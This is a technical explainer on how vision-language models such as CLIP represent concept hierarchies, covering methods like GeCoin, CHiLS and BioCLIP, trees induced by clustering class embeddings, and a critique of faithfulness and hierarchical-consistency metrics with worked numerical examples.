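$$\text{plain: } \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}, \qquad \text{projected: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{2-c^2}}.$$

The first is larger whenever c is between 0 and 1. Plain addition keeps the part of K that points in the same direction as q, and that part keeps the resulting vector closer to q's direction.

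Rewriting the formula shows what the projection does instead. For q of length 1,

$$q_{\text{new}} = (1 - q\cdot K)\,q + K.$$

This is ordinary addition with a smaller weight on the class name, here 0.2 instead of 1. The benefit could therefore come from a better balance between the name and the description, which one could look for directly by trying several weights. The published comparison can't separate these explanations because its "unconstrained" results for hierarchy sentences come from SHiNe, not from GeCoin with only the projection switched off.

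The version with subconcepts has a better geometric argument. It removes every part of K along the subconcepts, so if the subconcept vectors don't change, q keeps the same inner product with each of them and stays perpendicular to any difference between two subconcepts that it was perpendicular to before. The simple version doesn't guarantee this. For example, with subconcepts at (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), the difference (0, 1) is perpendicular to q but has an inner product of 0.6 with the projected vector.

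Wu and colleagues tested both versions with hierarchy sentences. Protecting only the concept gave 65.4 for phyla, and protecting its subconcepts as well gave 67.5. This fits their explanation, but protecting the subconcepts also removes more of the added text, which brings the result closer to the plain class name. Removing an equal number of random directions would test whether the subconcepts matter.

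Another result fits the theory poorly. When Wu and colleagues mixed 20% irrelevant concepts into the hierarchy, the average score with one of the weaker detectors fell from 46.5 to 43.0 for SHiNe and from 51.4 to 49.5 for GeCoin. They credit the projection with filtering out the noise. But the simple projection removes more of a relevant text's embedding than of an irrelevant one's. An embedding with a cosine of 0.8 to the class name keeps 60% of its length, while one with a cosine of 0.1 keeps 99.5%. GeCoin may be more robust because it keeps the class name as a separate part of the vector.

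### Narrower names for broad classes

Wu and colleagues also tested classification on ImageNet at six levels of generality, with CHiLS as a further comparison. CHiLS, a method from 2023, goes down the hierarchy instead of up. As Liang and Davis describe it, GPT-3 lists a fixed number of narrower classes for each class, and CLIP scores the image against both levels. The scores for the broader classes then adjust those for the narrower ones. These are the accuracies in percent:

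| Level | Classes | CLIP | CHiLS | SHiNe | GeCoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (broadest) | 10 | 56.2 | 73.8 | 50.4 | 61.3 |
| 2 | 29 | 56.8 | 67.2 | 60.9 | 67.9 |
| 3 | 128 | 43.3 | 62.2 | 54.7 | 59.8 |
| 4 | 466 | 55.2 | 70.1 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| 5 | 591 | 62.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 71.0 |
| 6 (narrowest) | 98 | 73.1 | 73.5 | 78.9 | 80.5 |
| Average | | 57.8 | 68.5 | 64.1 | 68.6 |

CHiLS and GeCoin have nearly the same average, but CHiLS helps more at the broadest level and GeCoin helps more at the narrowest. At the broadest level, CHiLS gains 17.6 points over CLIP and GeCoin gains 5.1, while SHiNe loses 5.8. At the narrowest level, CHiLS gains almost nothing.

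The likely reason is that CHiLS compares an image with the names of narrower classes instead of with a single vector for the broad class. Suppose that "animal" covers birds at (1, 0) and fish at (0, 1). Their average, rescaled to length 1, is (0.71, 0.71). Suppose also that "vehicle" is at (0.8, −0.6). A photograph of a bird at (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.71 to the average animal and 0.80 to "vehicle", so a method that uses the average would label it a vehicle. The photograph's similarity to "bird" is 1, so a method that uses the narrower names would label it correctly. CHiLS is slower, however, and processed 28 images per second compared with 146 for GeCoin.

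This remedy isn't available for a hierarchy of concept embeddings, because each concept has a single vector. CHiLS's large advantage at the top level suggests that this vector represents broad concepts poorly, and that adding sentences about parents and children to the average doesn't fully solve the problem.

### Why broad concepts are difficult

Plain CLIP classifies 56.2% of the images correctly when choosing among 10 broad classes and 73.1% when choosing among 98 narrow ones, even though random guessing would be right about ten times as often with the broad classes. Image search shows a similar tendency. *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures* (Sebastian, Hoppe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Rodriguez and colleagues in which concepts nearer the top of WordNet were harder to retrieve.

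Their own results are mixed. They used three collections of historical photographs and the Art and Architecture Thesaurus, a hierarchy of terms that museums and archives use for cataloguing. For each term, they measured how similar its photographs are to each other and how close the term's text vector is to the average photograph. Terms deeper in the hierarchy tended to have more similar photographs (rank correlation 0.25). But depth had no overall relation to how well CLIP retrieved the photographs (0.003), and the two were clearly related in only one of the three collections.

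The two measurements were almost unrelated, which helps explain this. Photographs of a narrow term may form a tight group while its name, such as "featherwork", lies far from them. A better description could then help by moving the text vector, but it can't make the photographs of a broad term more alike.

Sebastian and colleagues also trained CLIP further on the photographs, pairing each with its term and a shortened definition from the thesaurus. The text vectors moved closer to their photographs, especially for broader terms, and the average retrieval score (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.11 to about 0.26. They didn't train a version without the definitions, so it is unknown how much the ontology text contributed.

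Training on full chains of ancestors doesn't guarantee good vectors for broader concepts. BioCLIP, a version of CLIP for living things, learned from ordered taxonomic names. Tao, Sastry and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Flat Labels*, tested it on iNat21, a large collection of photographs of organisms, with texts that list every ancestor down to the level in question:

| Level | BioCLIP | After training within levels |
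|---|---|---|
| Kingdom | 86.3% | 98.9% |
| Phylum | 56.1% | 98.4% |
| Class | 41.7% | 67.2% |
| Order | 27.0% | 78.2% |
| Family | 30.4% | 78.7% |
| Genus | 47.2% | 68.4% |
| Species | 50.8% | 63.0% |

BioCLIP recognised species almost twice as often as orders, even though there are far fewer orders than species. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the contrastive loss, which treats the label "Carnivora" on a photograph of a wolf as a wrong answer for a lion in the same batch, although both animals belong to that order. To fix this, they compare species only with species and orders only with orders, and count all images with the same label as correct matches.

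The last column shows BioCLIP after further training with this rule on its original data. Training within levels raised the average over all levels from 48.5% to 79.0%. Part of this gain may come from the additional training itself, since another method that continued BioCLIP's training on the same data raised the average to 63.0%. The test texts listed the same ancestors before and after, so the improvement came from how the model had learned to use them. Its answers also became more consistent from level to level. When the model had to choose a kingdom first and then choose only among the descendants of each previous answer, it reached the right species for 33.6% of the images, up from 4.8%.

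## Extracting a tree and testing it against the model's predictions

BioCLIP's last test used step-by-step classification on a hierarchy that biologists had drawn up. The same method also works on a tree built from a model's own concept embeddings. This induced tree shows which classes the model places close together. Comparing the tree's predictions with the model's ordinary zero-shot predictions tests whether the tree also explains how the model classifies images.

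The idea slightly predates CLIP. In *NBDT*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) took the final layer of ordinary image classifiers, which holds one weight vector per class, and clustered these vectors into a tree. They used the tree to classify images and called the result a neural-backed decision tree. Keser and colleagues carried the method over to CLIP, and Schwalbe and colleagues applied it to 13 models and four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and CUB, a collection of 200 bird species.

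### Merging classes step by step

Schwalbe and colleagues start with one embedding for each leaf class, averaged over its training images, its texts or both. They then repeatedly merge the two closest groups until only one remains, which is the root of the tree. The distance between two groups is the average cosine distance over all pairs of classes with one from each group (average linkage).

Take four classes with these invented similarities:

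| | cat | dog | horse | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| dog | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| horse | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| truck | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |

1. Cat and dog have the highest similarity, 0.9, so they merge first.
2. The pair has an average similarity of 0.75 to horse and 0.3 to truck, while horse and truck are at 0.5. Horse joins the pair.
3. Truck joins last, with an average similarity of 0.37 to the three animals.

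Each merge also creates a vector for the new parent, the mean of its two children rescaled to length 1. If the children a and b have length 1, the parent's similarity to any other vector x follows from theirs:

$$p\cdot x = \frac{a\cdot x + b\cdot x}{\sqrt{2+2\,a\cdot b}}.$$

The parent of cat and dog therefore has a similarity of (0.7 + 0.8)/√3.8 = 0.77 to horse.

This step gives some classes more weight than others. The parent of all three animals is the mean of the horse vector and the cat-dog vector, so horse contributes half, and cat and dog contribute about a quarter each. If six classes join one at a time, the last one makes up half of the top vector and each of the first two only about 3%. The classes that join last are the least typical, so the vector for a broad group can mostly represent its outliers. Wan and colleagues avoided this by giving every leaf class under a parent the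 same weight in the average.

### Structure that the algorithm adds

Clustering returns a tree for any set of vectors, including random ones. It also never revises a merge, so a small early difference can change every later merge. Wu, Bien and Panigrahi (2025), in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence*, illustrate this with 30 points from two real groups. When they added a little randomness to the choice of merges, the two groups reappeared, but the points within each group merged in a different order, so the lower part of the original tree was less informative than it looked.

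They also derive a significance test for each merge, but its null hypothesis is that all points in the merged groups share the same mean. This is the wrong test for class embeddings, because cats and dogs certainly have different means and we need to know whether cats are closer to dogs than to horses. A more direct check would recompute the class vectors from random samples of the images and count how often each group reappears.

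Every merge joins exactly two groups, but a concept in an ontology can have any number of children. If cat, dog and horse were all equally similar, the algorithm would still have to merge two of them first. A binary tree over n classes always has n − 1 inner nodes, so a tree over ImageNet's 1,000 classes has 999. WordNet groups the same classes under 375 broader concepts, so at least 624 of the tree's inner nodes have no counterpart in WordNet.

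### Finding names for the inner nodes

The inner nodes start out as vectors without names. Schwalbe and colleagues encode WordNet's nouns and adjectives as text and match each node to a nearby entry. No two nodes may have the same name, so the algorithm chooses the assignment with the best total similarity. Suppose that the candidates for two nodes have these similarities:

| Node | mammal | carnivore |
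|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| cat, dog and horse | 0.79 | 0.70 |

"Mammal" is the closest name for both. Assigning it to the larger group gives a total of 0.79 + 0.78 = 1.57, against 1.50 the other way round, so the group containing cat and dog is named "carnivore". The rule works well here, but in a tree with hundreds of similar nodes, it can give a node a poorly fitting name because the better one was assigned to a neighbouring node.

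A node receives a name even if no entry fits. In a tree made from SigLIP's image embeddings, bird and deer share a parent called "avifaunal", an adjective for the birds of a region. The grouping may reflect outdoor backgrounds, but this isn't apparent from the name, which fits only the bird. Text names for nodes made from images are also uncertain because the modality gap means that even the nearest text may be far away.

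Keser and colleagues limited the candidates to concepts that ConceptNet, a network of everyday facts, links to one of the leaf classes. These concepts include parts, properties and materials as well as kinds. In a tree from a small CLIP model, the first fork was about "vehicle" and a later one about "meat".

Wan and colleagues instead named each node after the most specific WordNet concept that covers all its leaf classes. Such a name is always true of the classes, but it can be too broad to help, and WordNet has no entry for a group such as "things seen in water". They therefore tested the names on classes that the model had not seen in training. At a fork labelled "animal" and "vehicle", between 80% and 95% of images from new animal and vehicle classes went to the correct side. But 88% of seashore photographs, which needn't show any vehicle, went to the vehicle side, apparently because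 of the blue water, which the label doesn't cover.

### How wording and distance change the tree

Keser and colleagues tried several versions of the method on CIFAR-10. For the prompt, they compared the bare class name with "a photo of a" followed by the name. "Tree" is the accuracy of classifying images with the tree:

| CLIP model | Name: zero-shot | Name: tree | Photo prompt: zero-shot | Photo prompt: tree |
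|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70% | 46% | 69% | 67% |
| ViT-B/32 | 87% | 82% | 89% | 85% |
| ViT-L/14 | 91% | 85% | 95% | 92% |

For ResNet-50, the prompt made the tree 21 points more accurate, while zero-shot accuracy fell by one point. Evaluating trees therefore requires the same controls for wording as evaluating zero-shot accuracy, which is a poor guide to how wording affects the trees.

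They also compared three distances and four rules for measuring the distance between groups. Single linkage uses the closest pair of members, complete linkage the most distant pair, and average linkage the mean of all pairs, while Ward's method keeps the variance within groups small. In the example above, the similarity between cat-dog and horse is 0.8, 0.7 and 0.75 under the first three rules, respectively. The best combination used complete linkage with Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates, and then cosine similarity to classify images. Keser and colleagues did not cross-validate this choice, so it may not carry over to other data. The later study used cosine distance and average linkage instead.

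The distance matters most when vectors differ in length. *Hierarchical clustering with dot products recovers hidden tree structure* (2023) contrasts dot products with Euclidean distances for this purpose. Let the first two coordinates stand for "animal" and "vehicle" and the other three for what is particular to each class:

- cat = (2, 0, 1, 0, 0)
- dog = (2, 0, 0, 3, 0)
- truck = (0, 1, 0, 0, 1)

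By Euclidean distance, the cat is closer to the truck (2.6) than to the dog (3.2) because the dog has a large component of its own. The dot product is 4 for cat and dog, because they share the "animal" component, and 0 for cat and truck. Cosine similarity also places the cat closer to the dog, as does Euclidean distance once all vectors are scaled to length 1.

Keser and colleagues also built the leaf vectors from images. With ten images per class, tree accuracy was 61%, 86% and 80% for the three models, compared with 67%, 85% and 92% with text. Schwalbe and colleagues later averaged over the training images and found that images gave more accurate trees than text, so the earlier result is probably due to the small number of images.

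### Classifying images by descending the tree

Descending the tree by choosing the closer child at each fork gives a path to an answer, such as animal, mammal, cat. But the path can end at a different class from the one zero-shot classification picks. Averaging can cause this, as in the earlier example of a bird photograph that was closer to "vehicle" than to the average animal.

Schwalbe and colleagues note that such a difference can be useful. If a dataset has many animals and few vehicles, and coach is not one of its classes, a photograph of a coach may happen to lie closest to the horse class. The tree could still put it with the vehicles.

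They measure faithfulness by comparing the two accuracies:

$$\text{faithfulness ratio} = \frac{\text{tree accuracy}}{\text{zero-shot accuracy}}.$$

The table gives averages in percent over the 13 models and the three kinds of leaf vector, with the standard deviations:

| Dataset | Classes | Zero-shot | Tree | Faithfulness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 86.6 ± 8.6 | 82 ± 11 | 94.2 ± 6.8 |
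| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 63 ± 13 | 35 ± 14 | 55 ± 15 |
| CUB | 200 | 49 ± 33 | 22 ± 18 | 37 ± 16 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 67.5 ± 8.7 | 18 ± 11 | 26 ± 15 |

Most of the spread on ImageNet comes from the kind of leaf vector, not from differences between models. These are the faithfulness ratios for each kind:

| Dataset | Images | Images and text | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.9 ± 2.3 | 97.7 ± 1.1 | 88.1 ± 8.8 |
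| CIFAR-100 | 61.2 ± 7.3 | 66.4 ± 7.2 | 36.0 ± 8.8 |
| CUB | 56.2 ± 4.5 | 31.1 ± 4.8 | 25 ± 11 |
| ImageNet | 38.4 ± 3.6 | 34.2 ± 4.1 | 5.6 ± 4.3 |

On ImageNet, the text vectors classify well on their own, with a zero-shot accuracy of 62.7% against 68.5% for image vectors. But the tree built from the text vectors is right for only 3.3% of images, compared with 26.3% for the image tree, so the weakness must lie in the parent vectors or the grouping. The modality gap may contribute, since descending the tree involves comparing images with averages of texts. A tree built from text can look sensible and still be almost useless for explaining how the model classifies ImageNet photographs.

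The CUB result for text is more simply explained by leaf vectors that were already poor, since zero-shot accuracy was only 4.4%. The paper describes the CUB texts in one passage as combining WordNet with Llama 3's feature lists, and in another as using the feature lists alone. The low accuracy fits the second version, because feature lists without the bird's name gave 3.5% in Ma and colleagues' test. This row and the overall CUB average of 37% are therefore weak evidence about trees built from good descriptions.

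### Why larger trees do worse

A larger dataset needs more decisions, and a single wrong decision is enough to miss the correct class. If each decision is right with probability $q$, independently of the others, all $d$ decisions are right with probability $q^d$. With 25 decisions that are each right 97% of the time, the probability that all are right is about 47%.

The induced trees are also much deeper than they need to be:

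| Dataset | Average maximum depth | Depth of a balanced tree |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.3 ± 1.0 | 4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7 ± 3.7 | 7 |
| CUB | 25.0 ± 5.8 | 8 |
| ImageNet | 51 ± 22 | 10 |

Average linkage often adds classes to a large group one at a time, which produces long chains. The maximum depth applies only to the deepest class, and many images need fewer steps. A balanced ImageNet tree with ten steps would reach 74% accuracy overall if each step were 97% accurate, but balancing the tree may make each decision harder. At 94% per step, overall accuracy would be only 54%. *MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury et al., 2026) studied trees of written questions that generative models answered about an image. Accuracy averaged 81.6% at forks that divided the classes fairly evenly and 88.2% at lopsided ones.

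Depth can't be the full explanation, since text and image leaves gave very different results on the same classes. To find out where images leave the correct path, Schwalbe and colleagues calculated soft tree accuracy, the share of that path an image completes before going wrong. An image that goes wrong at the last of three steps scores 0.67. Soft tree accuracy averaged 89% on CIFAR-10, 59% on CIFAR-100, 36% on CUB and 39% on ImageNet.

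On ImageNet, soft accuracy is 28 points lower than zero-shot accuracy, even though only soft accuracy gives partial credit. The two would be close if most wrong turns came near the leaves, so many images leave the correct path early. But soft accuracy also depends on the tree's shape, because a class that splits off at the root can score only 0 or 1, while a class at the end of a long chain gets credit for many easy decisions.

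Part of the loss comes from committing to one branch at every fork. Wan and colleagues compared this with a softer rule that turns the similarities at each fork into probabilities and multiplies them along every path. Suppose the wrong branch at the root has a probability of 0.52, and the two classes within that branch have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The correct branch has a probability of 0.48, and its classes have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Step-by-step descent takes the wrong branch at the root and can't reach the correct class. The softer rule selects the correct class because its path probability is 0.48 × 0.95 = 0.46, compared with 0.52 × 0.55 = 0.29 for the best wrong class.

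They tested both rules on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, before and after training the network to make the tree's decisions correctly. TinyImageNet has 200 classes:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no tree | 94.97% | 75.92% | 64.13% |
| Step-by-step descent | 94.32% | 57.63% | 39.57% |
| Path probabilities | 94.38% | 61.93% | 45.51% |
| Descent after tree training | 94.50% | 74.29% | 61.60% |
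| Path probabilities after tree training | 94.82% | 77.09% | 63.77% |

Without tree training, the faithfulness ratio for descent falls from 99% to 76% and then 62% as the number of classes grows, so the decline isn't specific to CLIP. Path probabilities recover some of the loss, and training recovers most of it. But training changes the network, so the tree explains the new network instead of the original. That suits someone who wants an interpretable classifier, but it doesn't show what a description does to an existing CLIP model.

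Wan and colleagues also tested whether people could use the trees. Participants saw the decisions for three images, without the final step, and had to find the one that the model had misclassified. They succeeded in 237 of 600 responses, against 87 with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a prediction. Guessing would give about 200, so the trees were only slightly better than chance. (About 37% of the tree's errors occurred at the hidden last step, where nobody could have seen them.)

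In another survey, participants classified very blurry images with the help of two models that disagreed. The tree model and the ordinary network were each right for 30% of the images, but 52% of responses sided with the tree and 28% with the network. People found the tree more convincing even though it was no more accurate, which is a reason to test faithfulness before showing such explanations to users.

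### Agreement on individual images

The faithfulness ratio compares two totals, so it can be high even if the tree and the model are right about different images. If each classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, the ratio is 100%, but they might both be right on only 60 images. With the CIFAR-10 averages of 86.6% and 82%, they could give the same label to between 69% and 95% of the images.

Mesabah and colleagues counted the overlap for their question trees. They gave GPT-4o, Qwen-VL Max and Llama 3.2 the same images twice, once with a list of all classes to choose from and once with the questions of a tree. The tree did worse for every model on all four datasets: CIFAR-10, German traffic signs (GTSRB), handwritten digits (MNIST) and everyday objects (MSCOCO). The percentages below follow from their counts, pooled over the three models:

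| Dataset | Direct accuracy | Tree accuracy | Ratio | Direct successes that the tree also got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 51.8 | 38.5 | 74 | 62 |
| MNIST | 81.7 | 23.9 | 29 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.4 | 49.7 | 74 | 66 |
| MSCOCO | 57.1 | 30.0 | 53 | 46 |

The ratio overstates the overlap in every case, by up to 13 points, because the tree also gets some images right that the direct method gets wrong. The same problem applies to CLIP, but the size of the difference may not carry over, because these trees contain questions instead of averaged vectors and some of their errors were answers that a program couldn't interpret.

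Even the last column leaves out the images that both methods get wrong. An explanation of a model should also reproduce its mistakes, so a better measure is the share of all images to which the tree and zero-shot classification assign the same class, which can be computed without human labels. Keser and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that accuracy is only a proxy and that future experiments should compare the predictions directly. Schwalbe and colleagues kept the ratio. A random tree over the same leaf vectors would be a useful baseline, since two accurate classifiers agree on many images regardless of the tree's structure.

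### Stopping before the leaf

If an image matches none of a node's children well, it may be better to answer "vehicle" than to guess a type of vehicle. Schwalbe and colleagues set a threshold for each node at the 0.01 quantile of the similarities seen in training, so that about 1% of them fall below it. When the image's similarity to every child is below the threshold, the descent stops and the parent becomes the answer.

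The 1% threshold applies at every step, so if the checks were independent, 25 of them would stop 22% of ordinary images before they reached a leaf. The true share is probably lower because an unusual image is likely to fall below several thresholds at once.

To see whether stopping helps, they located the last correct node, the point where the ordinary descent leaves the path to the true class. They then counted the steps in the tree between that node and the answer:

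| Dataset | Ordinary descent | With early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.33 ± 0.20 | 0.35 ± 0.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.43 ± 0.59 | 2.12 ± 0.56 |
| CUB | 1.66 ± 0.60 | 1.11 ± 0.77 |
| ImageNet | 4.3 ± 1.0 | 2.47 ± 0.98 |

The benefit grows with the size of the tree and reaches 43% on ImageNet. But a short distance doesn't always mean a good answer. If the wrong turn comes two steps below the root, stopping at the root gives a distance of only 2, even though the root includes every class and so doesn't narrow down the answer. After adjusting for tree size, the ImageNet trees from text had a shorter average distance (0.104) than those from images (0.227), even though they classified far fewer images correctly. A fair control would stop equally often but at random nodes.

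The improvement disappears when the distance is measured in SUMO. The answer was on average 1.13 steps from the true class with early stopping and 1.00 without it on CIFAR-10, 4.3 and 4.2 on CIFAR-100, and 4.4 and 4.0 on ImageNet. Schwalbe and colleagues found no significant difference and concluded that early stopping does not change agreement with the ontology.

However, the two measurements count steps to different nodes. The first counts steps to the last correct node, which is often a broad group, so it favours broad answers. The second counts steps to the true class, which is specific, and it also depends on the names of the inner nodes. If a photograph of a deer stops at the parent of bird and deer, its position in the tree is correct, but the node's name, "avifaunal", is wrong for a deer. Measuring the distance to the true class in both the tree and SUMO would show whether the names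 explain the difference between the two results.

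## Scoring a tree against an ontology

An induced tree contains the same classes as the ontology, but it is binary and its inner nodes may have the wrong names, so a measure of agreement needs a rule for matching these nodes to concepts. Schwalbe and colleagues' main measure, the hierarchical consistency score, uses a simple rule and is quick to compute. But its formula as printed can give the maximum score to a tree that mixes animals with vehicles.

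### The hierarchical consistency score

For each node u of the tree, the score looks up the lowest common ancestor ρ(u), the most specific concept in the ontology that covers all the classes under u. For a node with cat and dog below it, this might be "animal", whatever name the node has received. A leaf class stands for itself. For each link from a node u to its child v, the score then counts the steps δ down the ontology from ρ(u) to ρ(v). A link with no downward path scores 0. Every other link scores

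$$S_{\text{edge}}(u \to v) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 0.5,$$

and the tree's score is the average over all links. With γ = 0.5, one or two steps give full marks, three steps give 0.67 and four give 0.5. The tolerance for two steps is deliberate, so that a tree can skip a level such as "mammal" without losing anything.

Take a small ontology in which "thing" is the parent of "animal" and "vehicle", "animal" the parent of cat and dog, and "vehicle" the parent of car and truck. The correct tree has six links of one step each, so it scores 1. Now consider a tree that pairs cat with car and dog with truck. Only "thing" covers both cat and car, and the same goes for dog and truck:

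| Links in the wrong tree | Path in the ontology | Steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| root to each pair (2 links) | thing to thing | 0 | 1, if zero steps count as full marks |
| each pair to its classes (4 links) | thing to cat, car, dog or truck | 2 | 1 |

At zero steps the formula divides by zero. If we treat the result as infinitely large, the cap reduces it to 1, and the wrong tree also scores 1. Every other tree over these classes does too, because no path in this ontology is longer than two steps.

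Scoring zero-step links as 0 instead would lower the wrong tree's score to 0.67, but it would also lower the scores of correct trees. If cat, dog and horse are all direct children of "animal", a binary tree must join two of them first, and that pair has the same common ancestor as all three, which creates a zero-step link. Leaving zero-step links out of the average avoids this, but the wrong tree then scores 1 again.

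The penalty for a missing path doesn't help either. The classes under a child node v are a subset of those under its parent u, so any concept that covers u's classes also covers v's. In a tree-shaped ontology, ρ(v) is therefore either ρ(u) or one of its descendants, and a downward path always exists. A wrong grouping can lower the score only by making some paths longer.

### The same example in a deeper ontology

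Suppose the ontology has more levels, with n steps from "thing" to each of the two groups and another n from each group to its classes. Every link in the correct tree then has n steps, so the tree scores 2/n for n of at least 2. The wrong tree has two links of zero steps and four of 2n steps, so it scores (1 + 2/n)/3.

| Steps per level (n) | Correct tree | Wrong tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
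| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The score separates the trees well at n = 2, but beyond n = 4 the wrong tree scores higher. Every link in the correct tree is penalized because the ontology has many concepts between a class and its group, while the wrong tree gets the maximum score for two uninformative links.

Schwalbe and colleagues estimate that the average depth in the three ontologies is about 4.5 steps, which is close to the favourable case. But depth varies, and the ImageNet hierarchy that Liang and Davis used has 13 levels. Like ImageNet, YAGO takes its upper levels from WordNet.

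### Names or common ancestors

An example in the paper doesn't fit the formula. Schwalbe and colleagues give a score of 0 to the link from "canine" to "equine" in a CIFAR-10 tree. This makes sense if the score compares the names of the nodes, since horses are not a kind of dog. But the "canine" node also contains every class under "equine", so by the formula it would stand for a broader concept, such as "mammal", which has a path down to the horse.

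The published scores fit the formula better than the example. On CIFAR-10, the trees made from images have a YAGO score of 0.707672, with a standard deviation of zero over the 13 models. Different models name their nodes differently, so a score based on names would be unlikely to be identical for all of them. On CUB, the trees made from images and text score exactly 1.0 in OpenCyc. A perfect score would be surprising if it depended on the names of 199 inner nodes, but it is easy to reach if many bird species map to the same few concepts and zero steps earn the maximum score.

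This evidence is indirect. The paper doesn't say how the score treats zero steps, or which concept it picks when a group has several lowest common ancestors, so it is unclear exactly what the published numbers measure. Anyone who wants to reuse the score should first check both points in the public code the paper links to.

### Scoring the names of the nodes

The paper's appendix has another measure, cluster consistency, which does use the names. It compares the name P of each inner node with the lowest common ancestor of what lies below it. If d is the number of steps between the two, the node scores

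$$S_1(P) = \frac{1}{1 + k\,d}, \qquad k \approx 0.225,$$

or 0 if there is no path. An exact match scores 1, a name one step away 0.82, and a name four or five steps away about 0.5.

Suppose that in the wrong tree above, the root is named "thing", the cat-car pair "animal" and the dog-truck pair "vehicle". The common ancestor is "thing" in all three cases, so the nodes score 1, 0.82 and 0.82, an average of 0.88. These scores assume that a path may run in either direction. A stricter rule, which requires the path to lead down from the name to the common ancestor, is clearly better here because it gives "animal" and "vehicle" a score of 0 for being too specific, which lowers the average to 0.33.

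Schwalbe and colleagues compared a strict, directed score with a lenient, undirected one, using 234 trees and SUMO. The two scores had a correlation of 0.86, and they reported only the lenient one. It isn't clear from the appendix how these scores relate to the two formulas.

The correlation between a tree's score and zero-shot accuracy can change sign depending on which score is used. Over 156 trees compared with YAGO, accuracy had a correlation of −0.30 with hierarchical consistency but +0.39 with a score listed as "Onto. Sim. 1", which appears to be cluster consistency. With SUMO and OpenCyc, both scores had negative correlations with accuracy. A claim that more accurate models have less plausible trees therefore needs to hold for more than one score.

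The rule that no two nodes may share a name also lowers cluster consistency. Suppose cat, dog and horse are all direct children of "animal" in the ontology. If the tree groups two of them first and then adds the third, the pair and the trio should both be named "animal", but only one can be, so even a perfect grouping loses points.

### Tree edit distance

Another approach is to count the changes needed to turn one tree into another, rather than check individual links. Schwalbe and colleagues use an unordered tree edit distance, which ignores the order of a node's children and allows three changes: deleting a node, inserting a node and renaming a leaf. They divide the minimum number of changes by the number needed to delete the first tree and build the second from scratch. The result is 0 for identical trees and at most 1.

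To judge whether an induced tree is plausible, the researchers look for the closest valid tree, which is the part of the ontology with the smallest distance to the induced tree. This search takes a lot of computation, so they also wanted a score that works link by link.

The correct and wrong trees for the four classes each have seven nodes, so replacing everything would take 14 changes. But swapping the labels of dog and car turns one tree into the other in two changes. The distance is therefore only 2/14, or about 0.14, even though every pair in the wrong tree is incorrect.

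Another tree joins cat and dog, then adds car, then truck, so it has one of the two correct pairs. The paper uses a constrained version of the distance, in which separate branches must stay separate. Matching the ontology then takes four changes: deleting car, deleting the node above it, inserting a vehicle node, and putting car back under that node. The distance is 0.29, twice that of the tree with no correct pair. Edit distance can therefore penalise an unusual shape more than a wrong grouping, which is a problem for average linkage because it produces long chains.

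Two alternatives rank these trees more sensibly. The first, which Schwalbe and colleagues used in their experiments on changing a model's hierarchy, converts each tree into a table of distances between its nodes and takes the Frobenius norm of the difference between the tables (the square root of the summed squared differences). For the four classes, this means counting the links between every pair. The second, which biologists use for evolutionary trees, checks which two classes the tree joins first in every set of three. For cat, dog and car, it should join cat and dog first.

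| Tree | Hierarchical consistency | Edit distance | Frobenius norm | Correct triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat with dog, car with truck | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| cat with dog, then car, then truck | 1 | 0.29 | 2.4 | 2 of 4 |
| cat with car, dog with truck | 1 | 0.14 | 5.7 | 0 of 4 |

Triple scores also don't depend on how many levels the ontology has between two concepts, and random guessing gives a baseline of one third. Skipping any three classes that the ontology treats as equally related avoids penalizing a binary tree for splits that the ontology doesn't have. Edit distance does penalize these splits. At least 624 inner nodes of an ImageNet tree have no counterpart in WordNet and must be deleted, so the distance can't fall below 0.18.

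### What a random tree would score

Of these measures, Schwalbe and colleagues give a random baseline only for edit distance. They generated 200 pairs of random binary trees with the same leaves for each size. The average distance was about 0.35 for trees with very few leaves and levelled off near 0.5 between 100 and 1,000 leaves (0.54 at 1,000). A distance of 0.4 would therefore be poor for a handful of classes but better than chance for ImageNet. This baseline suits comparisons between two induced trees, since both are binary, but comparisons with an ontology need a separate baseline because an ontology has a different shape.

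Hierarchical consistency needs a baseline even more, because a bad tree can get a high score. Imagine a large tree that mixes its classes so thoroughly that the common ancestor of every inner node is the root of the ontology. About half of its links run between inner nodes, have zero steps and score 1. The others run from the root to a class at depth D and score 2/D, for D of at least 2. The tree's score is roughly

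$$S \approx \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{2}{D}\right),$$

or 0.72 at the average depth of 4.5. A published value of 0.8 might sound like 80% agreement, but on this scale it could be a modest improvement over no agreement at all.

The remedy is to keep the tree and shuffle the classes among its leaves, the control that Nguyen and colleagues used for HAS violations. The shape of the tree, the number of links and the depths of the classes stay the same, so any difference in score comes from which classes are grouped together. In the four-class example, a third of all shuffles give the correct pairs. With two steps per level, the correct tree scores 1 and the average over shuffles is 0.78. With one step per level, both are 1, so the score doesn't distinguish between trees in that ontology. With five steps per level, the correct tree scores 0.40, which is below the shuffled average of 0.44.

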